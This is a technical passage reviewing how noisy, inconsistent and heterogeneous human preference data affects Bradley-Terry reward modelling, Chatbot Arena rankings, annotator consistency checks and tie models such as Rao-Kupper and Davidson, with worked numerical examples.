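Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with far more people. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed all the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were up to three days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognize.

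People departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient and less consistent when the features were evenly divided.

These percentages are on a different scale from the ones above. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, any two of their answers agree only 68% of the time. So "20% unstable" in the kidney study and "68% agreement" in the memory study can describe the same amount of noise. The usual-answer measure also overstates the stability of people who saw a scenario only a few times, because the experimenter works out the usual answer from the same responses. Someone who saw a scenario six times over three sessions and flipped a coin each time would seem 66% stable on average.

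Keswani and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's other choices and used the gap between the two options' scores to estimate how hard that person would find each repeated scenario. Answers changed more often when the gap was small. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern from random noise alone, although the researchers take it as evidence that the instability isn't just noise.

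Models fitted to separate sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which is better evidence of real change. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but independent noise would produce no such trend. Some people also came to rely more on the feature they cared about most. For the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, a reward model trained on one session tended to make more errors on later questions. A changed answer can therefore reflect a change in values, which the Bradley-Terry model assumes are fixed.

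Boerstler and colleagues' smaller study suggests that carelessness may not be the main reason people's answers change. Participants had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so misclicks can't explain why they departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time on the controversial pairs. They also took longer when they gave an unusual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 on the pair that split 53 to 47. On pairs that nearly everyone decided the same way, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time.

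These figures probably understate the noise in ordinary paid annotation, because people who return for repeated sessions and pass every attention check are likely to be more careful than average. But laypeople may have less settled views on kidney allocation than on which email they would rather send, which would make their answers here noisier. Reading a table of eight facts about a patient is also a different task from reading a page of text.

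### Ratings that move

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many answers in RLHF data don't reflect a preference. Political scientists have long known that people give such answers, called *non-attitudes*, to survey questions on which they have no opinion, and then answer differently when asked again. In the most striking example from the paper's data, one person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

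Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for people who had rated two nearly identical items. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases, or 20%. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the scores differed by that much in 240 of 673 cases, or 36%. The second figure overstates the inconsistency, because four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in ways that should affect the score. On the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%.

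They also classified 44 cases in PRISM in which a person had rated the same reply twice and given scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes and 14 to preferences that people had made up on the spot. Because they selected only cases with such a gap, the 44 show what inconsistency can look like but not how common it is.

None of these figures can be converted into a steepness, because a shift in ratings needn't change a comparison. A person in a generous mood may rate both answers 20 points higher and still prefer the same one. Ratings can also drift slowly. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated a set of images again after six months. The weighted kappa between the two sets of ratings was 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and most changes were to a neighboring score.

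Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a Bradley-Terry model with extra parameters for each person and item could account for all this, and that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts can reasonably count as having a weak preference for A. They object that such a model represents a person with no opinion and a person torn between two good reasons as the same near-even split, although a developer might want to discard the first person's answer and keep the second's.

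The less consistent people in PluriHarms also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so their inconsistency doesn't simply cancel out. Removing these people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Some of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

An annotator can answer consistently without meaning what the developer thinks they mean. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can agree perfectly with their own earlier answers while answering different questions.

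### Is disagreement between people noise?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets of responses to mostly real user requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair directly. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and the difference between the ratings gave the preference. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators favored different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

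They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the reasons into ten categories. A pair could have several:

| Apparent reason | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

On this reading, most disagreement is between people who want different things. If someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one reader may prefer the 356-word answer and another the 53-word one, and neither has made a mistake. Training a reward model as if the minority's votes were errors will then serve only the majority. Training on the majority verdict, which is common, makes this worse because it records a three-to-one vote simply as a win.

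The percentages are weaker evidence for this reading than they appear. Suppose four annotators have identical tastes and each picks the better response 88% of the time. All four agree with probability $0.88^4 + 0.12^4$, or 60%, so they disagree on 40% of pairs through noise alone. This calculation leaves out ties and slight preferences, but it shows that a divergence rate of 39% doesn't by itself imply any difference in taste. Zhang and colleagues assigned the reasons for disagreement after the fact, so those don't establish a difference in taste either. If one response is much longer than the other, a disagreement caused by a random click will also look like one about length.

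Asking the same people again would show whether a split reflects taste or noise. If those who preferred the short answer prefer it again a week later, the split is a matter of taste. The kidney study repeated its questions and found that disagreement on its controversial pairs was mostly taste, but that proportion may not hold for text.

Asking more people reduces the noise in the average whichever explanation is right. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertisements inside chatbot answers, split its human comparisons into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each. The reliability was 0.97 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match between the halves. Individual judgements are much less reliable. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that rating spoken responses with moderate reliability takes three or four raters per item, and good reliability takes about nine. But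 an average over many people can be highly reproducible without describing any particular person, as with the 53–47 split on the kidney pair.

### Checking annotators against themselves

A company that pays for comparisons usually checks how careful its annotators are by having an expert judge some of the same pairs, but a careful annotator can reasonably disagree with the expert. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose *self-consistency monitoring*, in which the company slips some pairs into an annotator's work twice and counts how often the answers match.

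In their model, an annotator has a lapse rate of $1-\eta$, so $\eta$ is the share of pairs that get their attention. Even an attentive annotator sometimes changes their answer, with probability $\delta/2$. The expected self-agreement is then

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}.$$

The kidney pair that split 53 to 47 shows why repeating a question can be a better check on annotators than comparing their answers with an expert's. Suppose the expert and the careful annotators each give their own usual answer 86% of the time. A careful annotator picked at random will agree with the expert only about 52% of the time, because nearly half of the careful annotators usually choose the other option, but will agree with themselves about 76% of the time. Someone who clicks at random scores 50% on both checks. Careful annotators therefore score only two percentage points above random clicking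 on the expert check, compared with 26 on the repeat check.

The advantage disappears if the disagreement comes from noise within each person. If everyone has the same preference and follows it 80% of the time, a careful annotator agrees with the expert 68% of the time and with themselves equally often. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small for a careful annotator, but this example implies a δ of 0.64.

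Repeats alone can't separate δ from η either. A self-agreement of 68% fits an annotator who pays full attention to close pairs, and it also fits one who pays attention to 36% of the pairs and answers those the same way every time. Golden questions help tell the two apart.

An annotator can also game the check by following a simple rule. Someone who always clicks the left-hand response will match all their earlier answers if the two sides stay in place on the repeat, and none of them if the company swaps the sides. Swapping doesn't catch someone who always picks the longer response without reading it.

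## Does one logistic curve fit how people choose?

The Bradley-Terry model treats choice as random, so inconsistent answers don't refute it. It makes three assumptions about the pattern of inconsistency: the probability of a vote is a logistic function of the value gap, the steepness β is the same for every pair, and one set of values covers everyone who votes. A dataset can violate any one of these assumptions and still satisfy the others.

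### The shape of the curve

Because the logistic curve and Thurstone's normal curve are so close, it takes a lot of data to tell them apart. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the logistic curve predicts that A beats C 90.0% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 91.1%. An experimenter would need about 5,000 votes on each of the three pairs to separate these predictions by two standard errors. In 1992, Stern fitted the family of curves from his race model to several sports datasets and got almost identical fits. He concluded that such models are practically equivalent at the usual sample sizes.

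One can also drop the assumption of a fixed curve. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) starts with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, which gives each pair a value gap, and then replaces the logistic curve with the best-fitting curve that never goes down. To find this curve, the method sorts the pairs by gap, and wherever a larger gap comes with a lower win rate, it merges the neighboring pairs and gives them their average win rate. One can then refit the values under the new curve and repeat both steps.

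He tested the method on one season each of Premier League football (20 teams, 380 matches), Major League Baseball (30 teams, 2,430 games) and men's professional tennis (457 players, 2,944 matches), hiding some pairs and predicting their results. In football and baseball, the free curve predicted better only when he trained it on a small share of the pairs. In tennis, it predicted better over a wider range of training shares. It also ranked the competitors better in most cases, partly because it can be flat around a gap of zero, which leaves some pairs undecided.

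This is weak evidence against the logistic curve. In Yamasaki's simulations, a free curve helps with scarce data even when the logistic curve is correct, because the ordinary fit produces gaps that are far too large. Only gains with plentiful data point to a wrong curve. Yamasaki suggests the tennis gains might be of this kind, but only 2,522 of the 104,196 possible pairs of players had met, so those data are scarce too. All three datasets also record sports results rather than people's judgments.

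### Near copies

There is better reason to doubt that every pair has the same steepness. People find it easier to say which of two rectangles of equal width is larger than to compare a rectangle with a circle, even if the areas differ by the same amount. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people choose more decisively between options of a similar kind (Tversky and Russo, 1969, is one of the early studies). Language models come in families of near copies, so a leaderboard should show the same effect.

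*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B, two sizes of the same Meta model, met in 7,797 votes that had a clear winner. Based on both models' results against other models, the larger one should have won 60.3% of these votes, but it won 64.7%.

To see whether this is general, they sorted the pairs by kinship before looking at any votes, and gave each kind of pair its own steepness:

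$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \beta_{\text{kind}}\,(u_A - u_B), \qquad \beta_{\text{unrelated}} = 1.$$

Votes alone can't identify a separate steepness for every pair. Here there are only three to estimate, and unrelated pairs set the unit. Without ties, and with at least 50 votes per pair, the estimates for 2023–24 were:

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Steepness | 95% interval | Steepness in 2025 votes |
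|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Same lab, other generations | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

A steepness of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and one of 70% into 76%. The 2025 column comes from a later release with 53 newer models and about a thirteenth as many votes. Its three estimates differ significantly from 1 when taken together, but each one alone is uncertain.

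Bakshi and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't rely on a joint fit. For each pair with at least three shared opponents, they compared the log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by those opponents. If log-odds add, the two should be equal on average, giving a slope of 1. The slope was 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes, 1.10 for models from the same lab and 0.99 for unrelated models. The result for unrelated models is the best evidence from human votes for the Bradley-Terry model, because it shows that the multiplication rule for odds holds almost exactly, on average, across a large and varied set of pairs.

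Launch timing doesn't explain the effect. Arena often tests a new model heavily against its predecessor just after launch, but the steepness between versions was still 1.36 when every model had a separate value for each week, and it rose to 1.64 when each model's first four weeks were dropped. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a steepness of 0.99. How ties are counted matters more. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, as in Arena's own method, the three estimates fall to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

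Similarity between two models' answers also predicts the steepness of the curve. In the 2025 votes, steepness rose by 12% for each standard deviation of similarity in wording, and once the analysis included wording, model family added almost nothing to the prediction. In the 2024 votes, similarity in formatting was the best predictor, and model family still improved the prediction. Similarity in meaning was a weaker predictor in both years.

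Shared errors, which cancel in a comparison, offer a simple explanation. In Thurstone's model, errors with correlation ρ raise the steepness by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

compared with independent errors. A factor of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* has the opposite prediction, that people choose less decisively between options that are hard to tell apart, and the Arena votes go against it.

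### Similarity, or differences between voters?

The same pattern can arise when all comparisons are equally easy. Suppose every voter follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 and gives version 2 of a chatbot a value 1 higher than version 1. Both versions have the same chatty style, which half the voters love and half hate. Against an outside model, version 2's log-odds of winning are 2.5 among voters who love the style and −1.5 among the rest, while version 1's are 1.5 and −2.5.

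| Comparison | Style lovers | Style haters | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 beats outsider | 92% | 18% | 55% |
| Version 1 beats outsider | 82% | 8% | 45% |
| Version 2 beats version 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |

The pooled results against the outsider imply that version 2 should beat version 1 about 61% of the time, but it wins 73%, so the curve for this pair seems to have a steepness of 2.3. Disagreement about style flattens the curve for votes against the outsider but cancels out when people compare the two versions directly.

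Differences between prompts can have the same effect if two related models tend to do well on the same questions. Bakshi and colleagues sorted the prompts into 20 topics and let each model's value vary by topic. The estimates didn't fall, but two prompts on the same topic can still differ a lot. Bakshi and colleagues accept that Arena votes can't separate similarity within one vote from differences between voters.

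They also tested Luce's axiom directly, which requires menus of three. If Debreu's objection is right, adding a near copy of an answer should take votes mainly from the answer it resembles. Four language models acted as judges and made 138,400 choices between answers to 200 prompts. When a near copy of one answer replaced an unrelated answer of similar strength, the log-odds of choosing the remaining dissimilar answer over the copied one rose by 0.10 (interval 0.05 to 0.16). Within single prompts, the rise was only 0.03 and could be zero. Much of the effect may therefore come from pooling prompts on which related models do well or badly together.

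There is less human data on menus. In PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings from the previous section, people rated two to four answers on one screen. After adjusting for each model's average, ratings of two versions of the same model had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models, which is consistent with shared noise. But adding a near copy had a clear effect on people's choices for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

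Correcting for kinship has little effect on rankings. It moved the average model by 2.2 Elo points and the most affected one by 8, and no two related models from the same generation swapped places, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. On votes not used in the fit, the uncorrected log-odds between related models were about 9% too close to zero. The correction roughly halved this error, but when Bakshi and colleagues applied it unchanged to later releases, they couldn't show that it improved the predicted odds.

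Reward models may have a similar problem, since they are often trained on comparisons of two responses from the same language model, which are about as close to copies as two responses can be. In a large set of human comparisons of summaries, the estimated curve was 1.17 times as steep for pairs from one model as for pairs of a human and a machine summary. But the estimates were 1.02 and 1.08 when the training and validation parts were fitted separately, and people chose less decisively when two summaries were more alike in meaning. Bakshi and colleagues call this test inconclusive.

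### Do preferences run in circles?

Even if the steepness differs between kinds of pair, the model still predicts that the higher-valued option in each pair wins most of the votes. A stable cycle, in which most people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, is a more serious problem because no set of values can reproduce it. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) present such cycles as a known fact about human preferences and say they arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons, but they give no data.

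In the classic experiment, from 1969, Amos Tversky offered students pairs of gambles from a set of five. The prize fell in small steps from \$5 to \$4 as the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Students who ignore small differences in chance will choose the bigger prize between neighboring gambles. But the difference in chance between the first and last gambles is too large to ignore, so they will choose the safer one, and their preferences form a cycle. Most of the eight students showed this pattern.

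However, Tversky had picked these eight students from a group of eighteen because they had shown the same tendency in a pretest. Iverson and Falmagne reanalyzed his data in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation of weak transitivity in only one student. Cycles are easy to produce by chance. Five gambles form ten pairs, which allow 1,024 possible sets of majorities if no pair ends in a tie, and only 120 of those sets are consistent with a ranking. If someone flips a coin for every choice and no pair ends in a tie, the majorities will therefore contain at least one cycle 88% of the time.

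So the experiment shows how a cycle could arise, but it is poor evidence that cycles are common. Chatbot Arena votes also provide little evidence that they are. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a model that gives each chatbot extra numbers to represent rock-paper-scissors patterns. On votes not used for fitting, this model and two other flexible ones improved the average log loss per vote by at most 0.0002, from about 1.05. For pairs of chatbots not in the fitting data, their predictions were worse than the ordinary model's. If there are stable cycles among these chatbots, they are too small or too rare to help predict votes. Preferences over individual prompts or answers could still cycle, since averaging over thousands of questions can hide such cycles.

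### Testing the whole model at once

A formal test asks whether some set of values could have produced the data, without specifying what might be wrong. In Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, the starting point is the ratio form of the model. With strengths γ, it requires

$$(\gamma_A + \gamma_B)\,P(A \succ B) = \gamma_A$$

for every pair. They estimate the strengths and combine the squared differences between the two sides into one number, which is large when the model fits badly.

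The limit on acceptable misfit depends on the number of votes. One way to set it is to simulate many datasets that follow the Bradley-Terry model and take the value that only 5% of them exceed. Another uses the rule from the first section that cycles in the two directions are equally likely. It repeatedly picks a cycle in the data, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and reverses it. If the model is right, the shuffled datasets this produces are as likely as the original, so they show how much misfit chance alone would produce.

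Makur and Singh prove that when every pair of $n$ options is compared $k$ times, the smallest misfit any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nk}$. With many options, a few comparisons per pair are therefore enough to detect a small misfit.

For one-day cricket between eight national teams from 1999 to 2017, the test rejected the model over most time spans. For fifteen American football teams from 2001 to 2016, the model fitted well over the most recent few seasons but not over longer periods. Neither result is much evidence about the logistic curve, because the test treats home and away games separately, so home advantage in cricket counts as misfit, and football teams change over a decade. Human comparisons have similar problems when raters favor the answer on the left, or when a chatbot changes but keeps its name.

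The Arena votes allow a rough estimate of how far human choices depart from the model. Pearson's chi-squared statistic compares observed and predicted wins. Divided by its degrees of freedom, it should be close to 1 if the model is right and votes are independent. Bakshi and colleagues report 1.71 for the 2023–24 votes. With 2,650 pairs, that is too high to be chance, but with about 430 votes for the average pair, a typical error of two percentage points in the predicted win rates would produce it. So the model is wrong, but not by much for most pairs. The 2025 figure is 1.13, which may be lower partly because each pair received few votes.

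### What pooling does to the curve

Pooling voters who differ only in steepness compresses the large gaps, as an earlier section showed. The compression can be severe, for example if half the voters have a β of 0.5 and half have a β of 4.

| Gap | β = 0.5 | β = 4 | Pooled vote | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 98% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 73% | over 99.9% | 87% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 82% | over 99.9% | 91% | 2.3 |

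When the gap triples from 1 to 3, the pooled log-odds rise only from 1.4 to 2.3. A Bradley-Terry model that matched the vote at a gap of 1 would predict log-odds of 4.2 at a gap of 3, or 99% instead of 91%. The careful voters already choose the higher-valued option almost every time at a gap of 1, so any further rise comes from the noisy half. An analyst could easily mistake this flattening for lapses. A free curve like Yamasaki's could fit the pooled vote.

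When voters have different values, no curve fitted to their pooled votes can recover their individual preferences. Suppose half the voters have a gap of +3 between A and B and the other half have a gap of −3. Each voter chooses their favorite 95% of the time, but the pooled vote is 50%, so the fitted gap is zero even though nobody is indifferent.

The pooled vote doesn't measure the average value either. Suppose 80% of people prefer A by 1 and 20% prefer B by 6. A gets 59% of the votes, although the average gap favors B by 0.4. Strong feelings have little effect on the count, because someone with a gap of 6 already votes for B more than 99% of the time. (This assumes that we can compare the size of gaps between people, which the votes themselves can't tell us.)

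Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who is voting or what they want the answer for. They proved that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks options by *Borda count*, an option's average win rate against all the others. This is because a Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each option's total wins, as described in the first section. If every pair has the same number of votes, the option with more wins gets the higher value, regardless of which opponents it beat.

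A developer can't identify the groups from pairwise votes alone, according to a result by Qin and colleagues that Raheja and Pochhi report. In one population, for example, half the people might rank three answers ABC and half CBA. In another, half might rank them BAC and half CAB. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so the pooled votes look the same, even though everyone in the first puts B in the middle and everyone in the second puts A there. Asking each person to rank all three answers would reveal the difference, and so would linking several votes by the same person.

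### What a fitted value means when the model is false

If no set of values fits, maximum likelihood still returns one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that with unlimited votes, the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{AB}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{AB}\,\big\|\,\sigma(u_A-u_B)\big),$$

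where $p_{AB}$ is the true share of people who choose A over B, $w_{AB}$ is the share of comparisons that involve this pair, and KL here measures how far the predicted split of votes is from the true one. The fitted values are thus the closest that a Bradley-Terry model can get to the true choice probabilities, with the most frequently compared pairs counting most. If the model is true, the weights make no difference, because one set of values brings every term to zero. If it is false, the values depend on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

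The order can depend on it too. Suppose 60% of people rank the answers ABC and 40% rank them BCA, and nobody makes mistakes.

| Pair | True share | Fit with equal votes on all pairs | Fit without votes on B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% | 60% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% | 50% |

With equal votes on all three pairs, B ranks first because it has the most total wins, even though 60% of people prefer A to B. If nobody compares B with C, A ranks first. Both fits use unlimited votes from the same people, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference. The fitting method can also change the ranking. Makur and Singh estimate strengths with a random walk that moves from option to option as each loses a comparison. They construct a case where this method ranks options differently from total wins, even though every pair has been compared and the misfit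 is small.

Pukdee and colleagues also show what the values represent in a case where the model fits perfectly. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two sources, with probabilities $p_+(y)$ and $p_-(y)$. Then the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, with

$$u(y) = \log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}.$$

The value of a response is the log of the ratio between how often it appears as a winner and how often it appears as a loser. A developer can create winners and losers without asking anyone to choose, by having one generator write the "good" responses and another write the "bad" ones. A perfect fit to that dataset would not be evidence of how people choose.

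### What robust standard errors repair

Analysts who doubt their model often report *robust* standard errors, as Chiang and colleagues did for Chatbot Arena. The usual formula relies on the model to say how much the votes should vary. For a single fitted number, let $H$ be the average curvature of the log-likelihood and $J$ the average squared slope, both per vote. The variance of the estimate is then about

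$$\frac{J}{nH^2}$$

for $n$ independent votes. If the model is true, $J$ equals $H$ and this reduces to $1/(nH)$, the inverse of the total Fisher information. If it is false, they can differ, and the robust method estimates $J$ from the votes themselves. In the example above, the average squared slope for the votes on A and C is 0.27, whereas the fitted model implies 0.17.

A robust interval gives a more accurate measure of the uncertainty in the closest fit, but it doesn't move that fit closer to the truth. With equal votes on all pairs, the fitted gap between A and B is about −0.3, while the true log-odds are +0.4. As votes accumulate, a robust interval shrinks around −0.3, just as an ordinary one does.

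The basic robust formula also treats votes as independent, which they aren't if one person casts many. Suppose ten people are chosen at random from the population in which half the people have a gap of +3 and half have −3, and each votes 100 times on the same pair. A formula that assumes 1,000 independent votes gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for A's share. The true figure is about 14 points, because the result depends almost entirely on which ten people took part. Grouping the votes by person can correct for this, but ten people are too few for the correction to be reliable.

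Bakshi and colleagues simulated how this affects a lab testing a new version, assuming that their estimates of the steepness are right. If the lab spreads its votes over unrelated opponents and uses an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to estimate the new version's win rate against the old one, the estimate stays about 2.5 percentage points off however many votes the lab collects. If people compare the two versions directly, about 260 votes give the win rate with a typical error of 3 points, and 1,000 votes reduce the error to 1.5 points.

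## How can a choice model include indifference?

The curve for related chatbots looked steeper or shallower in the Arena votes depending on whether the analysts dropped ties or counted them as half-wins. They had to adjust for ties in some such way because the Bradley-Terry model's outcomes are strictly binary (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019), with no probability for the answer "equal". When two options have the same value, the model assumes that everyone still picks a winner, at random.

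A model with indifference needs a third probability, which should be highest for equal options and fall as the gap between them grows in either direction. Rao and Kupper derived one of the two standard proposals from the limits of perception in 1967, and Davidson derived the other from Luce's choice axiom in 1970.

### A threshold on the perceived gap

Suppose a person comparing A with B perceives the value gap $d$ plus a random error $\varepsilon$. Rao and Kupper reasoned that someone who can't detect a small difference will declare a tie. The *indifference threshold* α is the smallest perceived gap at which the person states a preference. They choose A if $d+\varepsilon$ is above α, choose B if it is below −α, and answer "equal" if it is in between.

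With the logistic noise of the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that $d+\varepsilon$ exceeds α is $\sigma(d-\alpha)$, so

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-d-\alpha),$$

and the probability of a tie is whatever remains. Multiplying out gives

$$P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ A).$$

The curve for choosing A is the Bradley-Terry curve shifted right by α. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, writes this probability in terms of strengths as $\gamma_A/(\gamma_A + e^{\alpha}\gamma_B)$. This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A over an option $e^\alpha$ times as strong as B.

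Equal options tie with probability $(e^\alpha-1)/(e^\alpha+1)$. When α is zero, there are no ties and the model is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Equal options tie half the time when α is log 3, about 1.10. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) assumes this value when it adds ties to DPO.

With the steepness β written out, the chance of choosing A is $\sigma(\beta(d-\alpha))$. Doubling β while halving α and every value changes nothing, so ties can't reveal β on their own. They do provide a unit, because votes determine how large a gap is compared with the threshold. Write $L_A$ for the log-odds of choosing A against giving any other answer, and $L_B$ for the same with B. Then

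$$\beta d = \frac{L_A - L_B}{2}, \qquad \beta\alpha = -\frac{L_A + L_B}{2}.$$

If 71% of people choose A, 25% answer "equal" and 4% choose B, then $L_A$ is log(71/29), or 0.90, and $L_B$ is log(4/96), or −3.18. This gives a βd of 2.04 and a βα of 1.14, so A's lead over B is about 1.8 times the threshold.

Noise makes people call equal options equal less often, because a random error can push the perceived gap past the threshold. With α fixed at 1.10, equal options tie 80% of the time at a β of 2, 50% at a β of 1 and 27% at a β of 0.5. A rater who rarely answers "equal" may notice small differences, have a low threshold, or simply be noisy.

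The threshold works with any link function. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) gives the general version, in which two options tie whenever the hidden difference lies between −α and α. TrueSkill, a rating system for online games that Herbrich and colleagues published in 2006, uses normal noise and calls the threshold a *draw margin*. If we match the normal curve to the logistic one as before and again let equal players draw half the time, a player ahead by 2 on the logistic scale wins 69% of games, draws 28% and loses 3%. With logistic noise the figures are 71%, 25% and 4%, so the choice of curve makes little difference here either.

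### A tie rate that respects Luce's axiom

Luce's axiom requires the odds of A against B to equal $\gamma_A/\gamma_B$, or $e^d$, whatever other answers are available. The Rao-Kupper model violates it. At a gap of 2 with α = log 3, people who state a preference choose A with odds of about 16 to 1, while the axiom requires $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1.

Davidson kept the axiom and added one assumption, that the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

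$$P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu\sqrt{P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ A)}.$$

The model follows in two steps. Since the odds of A against B are $e^d$, we can write the win probabilities as $k e^{d/2}$ and $k e^{-d/2}$ for some number $k$. Their geometric mean is $k$, so the probability of a tie is $2\nu k$. The three probabilities must sum to one, which determines $k$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}.$$

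Equal options tie with probability $\nu/(1+\nu)$, so they tie half the time when ν = 1, and setting ν = 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model. Some writers, including Hunter, write the whole factor 2ν as a single letter, so their tie parameter is twice as large.

According to Hunter, Davidson chose the geometric mean because values, which are the logarithms of strengths, lie on a linear scale. The geometric mean of two strengths corresponds to the ordinary average of their values. This choice is mathematically convenient, but the model doesn't explain what happens in someone who answers "equal". Davidson called $1/(2\nu)$ an index of discrimination, so in his model many ties mean poor discrimination. In the Rao-Kupper model, many ties between equal options can also mean that the person perceives them accurately.

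### How much do the two models differ?

The table sets both models to tie half the time at a gap of zero. Each cell gives the percentages for A, "equal" and B.

| Gap $d$ | Rao-Kupper (α = log 3) | Davidson (ν = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 / 50 / 25 | 25 / 50 / 25 |
| 1 | 48 / 42 / 11 | 39 / 47 / 14 |
| 2 | 71 / 25 / 4 | 53 / 39 / 7 |
| 4 | 95 / 5 / 0.6 | 78 / 21 / 1.4 |
| 6 | 99.3 / 0.7 / 0.1 | 91 / 9 / 0.2 |

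At a gap of 2, Davidson's model predicts more than 1.5 times as many ties as Rao and Kupper's, but much of this difference is due to scale. A gap of 3 in Davidson's model gives 67%, 30% and 3%, which is close to the Rao-Kupper row for a gap of 2. Fitting both models to the same votes will therefore give larger gaps in Davidson's model but fairly similar predictions.

We can't choose between the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models from votes on a single pair. Each model has two free numbers and the votes supply two free percentages, so both fit perfectly. The split of 71%, 25% and 4% gives a gap of 2.0 under Rao-Kupper and 2.9 under Davidson, with ν = 0.74.

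We need pairs with different gaps to tell the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models apart. In the Rao-Kupper model, the share of ties divided by the *product* of the two win shares is the same for every pair, while Davidson's model uses the *square root* of that product instead. Their predictions differ most on lopsided pairs. Suppose equal options tie half the time, and on some other pair A gets 95% of the answers. Both models predict that most of the remaining answers are ties, but Rao-Kupper predicts a vote for B once in about 170 answers and Davidson only once in about 1,560. In practice, careless clicks could easily produce more votes for B than either model predicts.

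A recorded tie also affects the fitted values differently in the two models, and Chen and colleagues derive the slopes for both. When the fitted gap is 2, a tie pulls it towards zero with a strength of 0.67 under Rao-Kupper and 0.23 under Davidson. The pull can approach 1 under Rao-Kupper but never exceeds one half under Davidson, because ties between unequal options are less surprising under Davidson.

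An objection to Davidson's model is that ties within a pair don't affect the estimated gap for that pair. Suppose A gets 3 votes, B gets 1 and 96 people answer "equal". Davidson's model estimates the gap as log 3, about 1.10, the same as if the 96 had not voted, although most people would take so many ties as a sign that the options are close. The Rao-Kupper model estimates a gap of 0.56, with a threshold of about 4.

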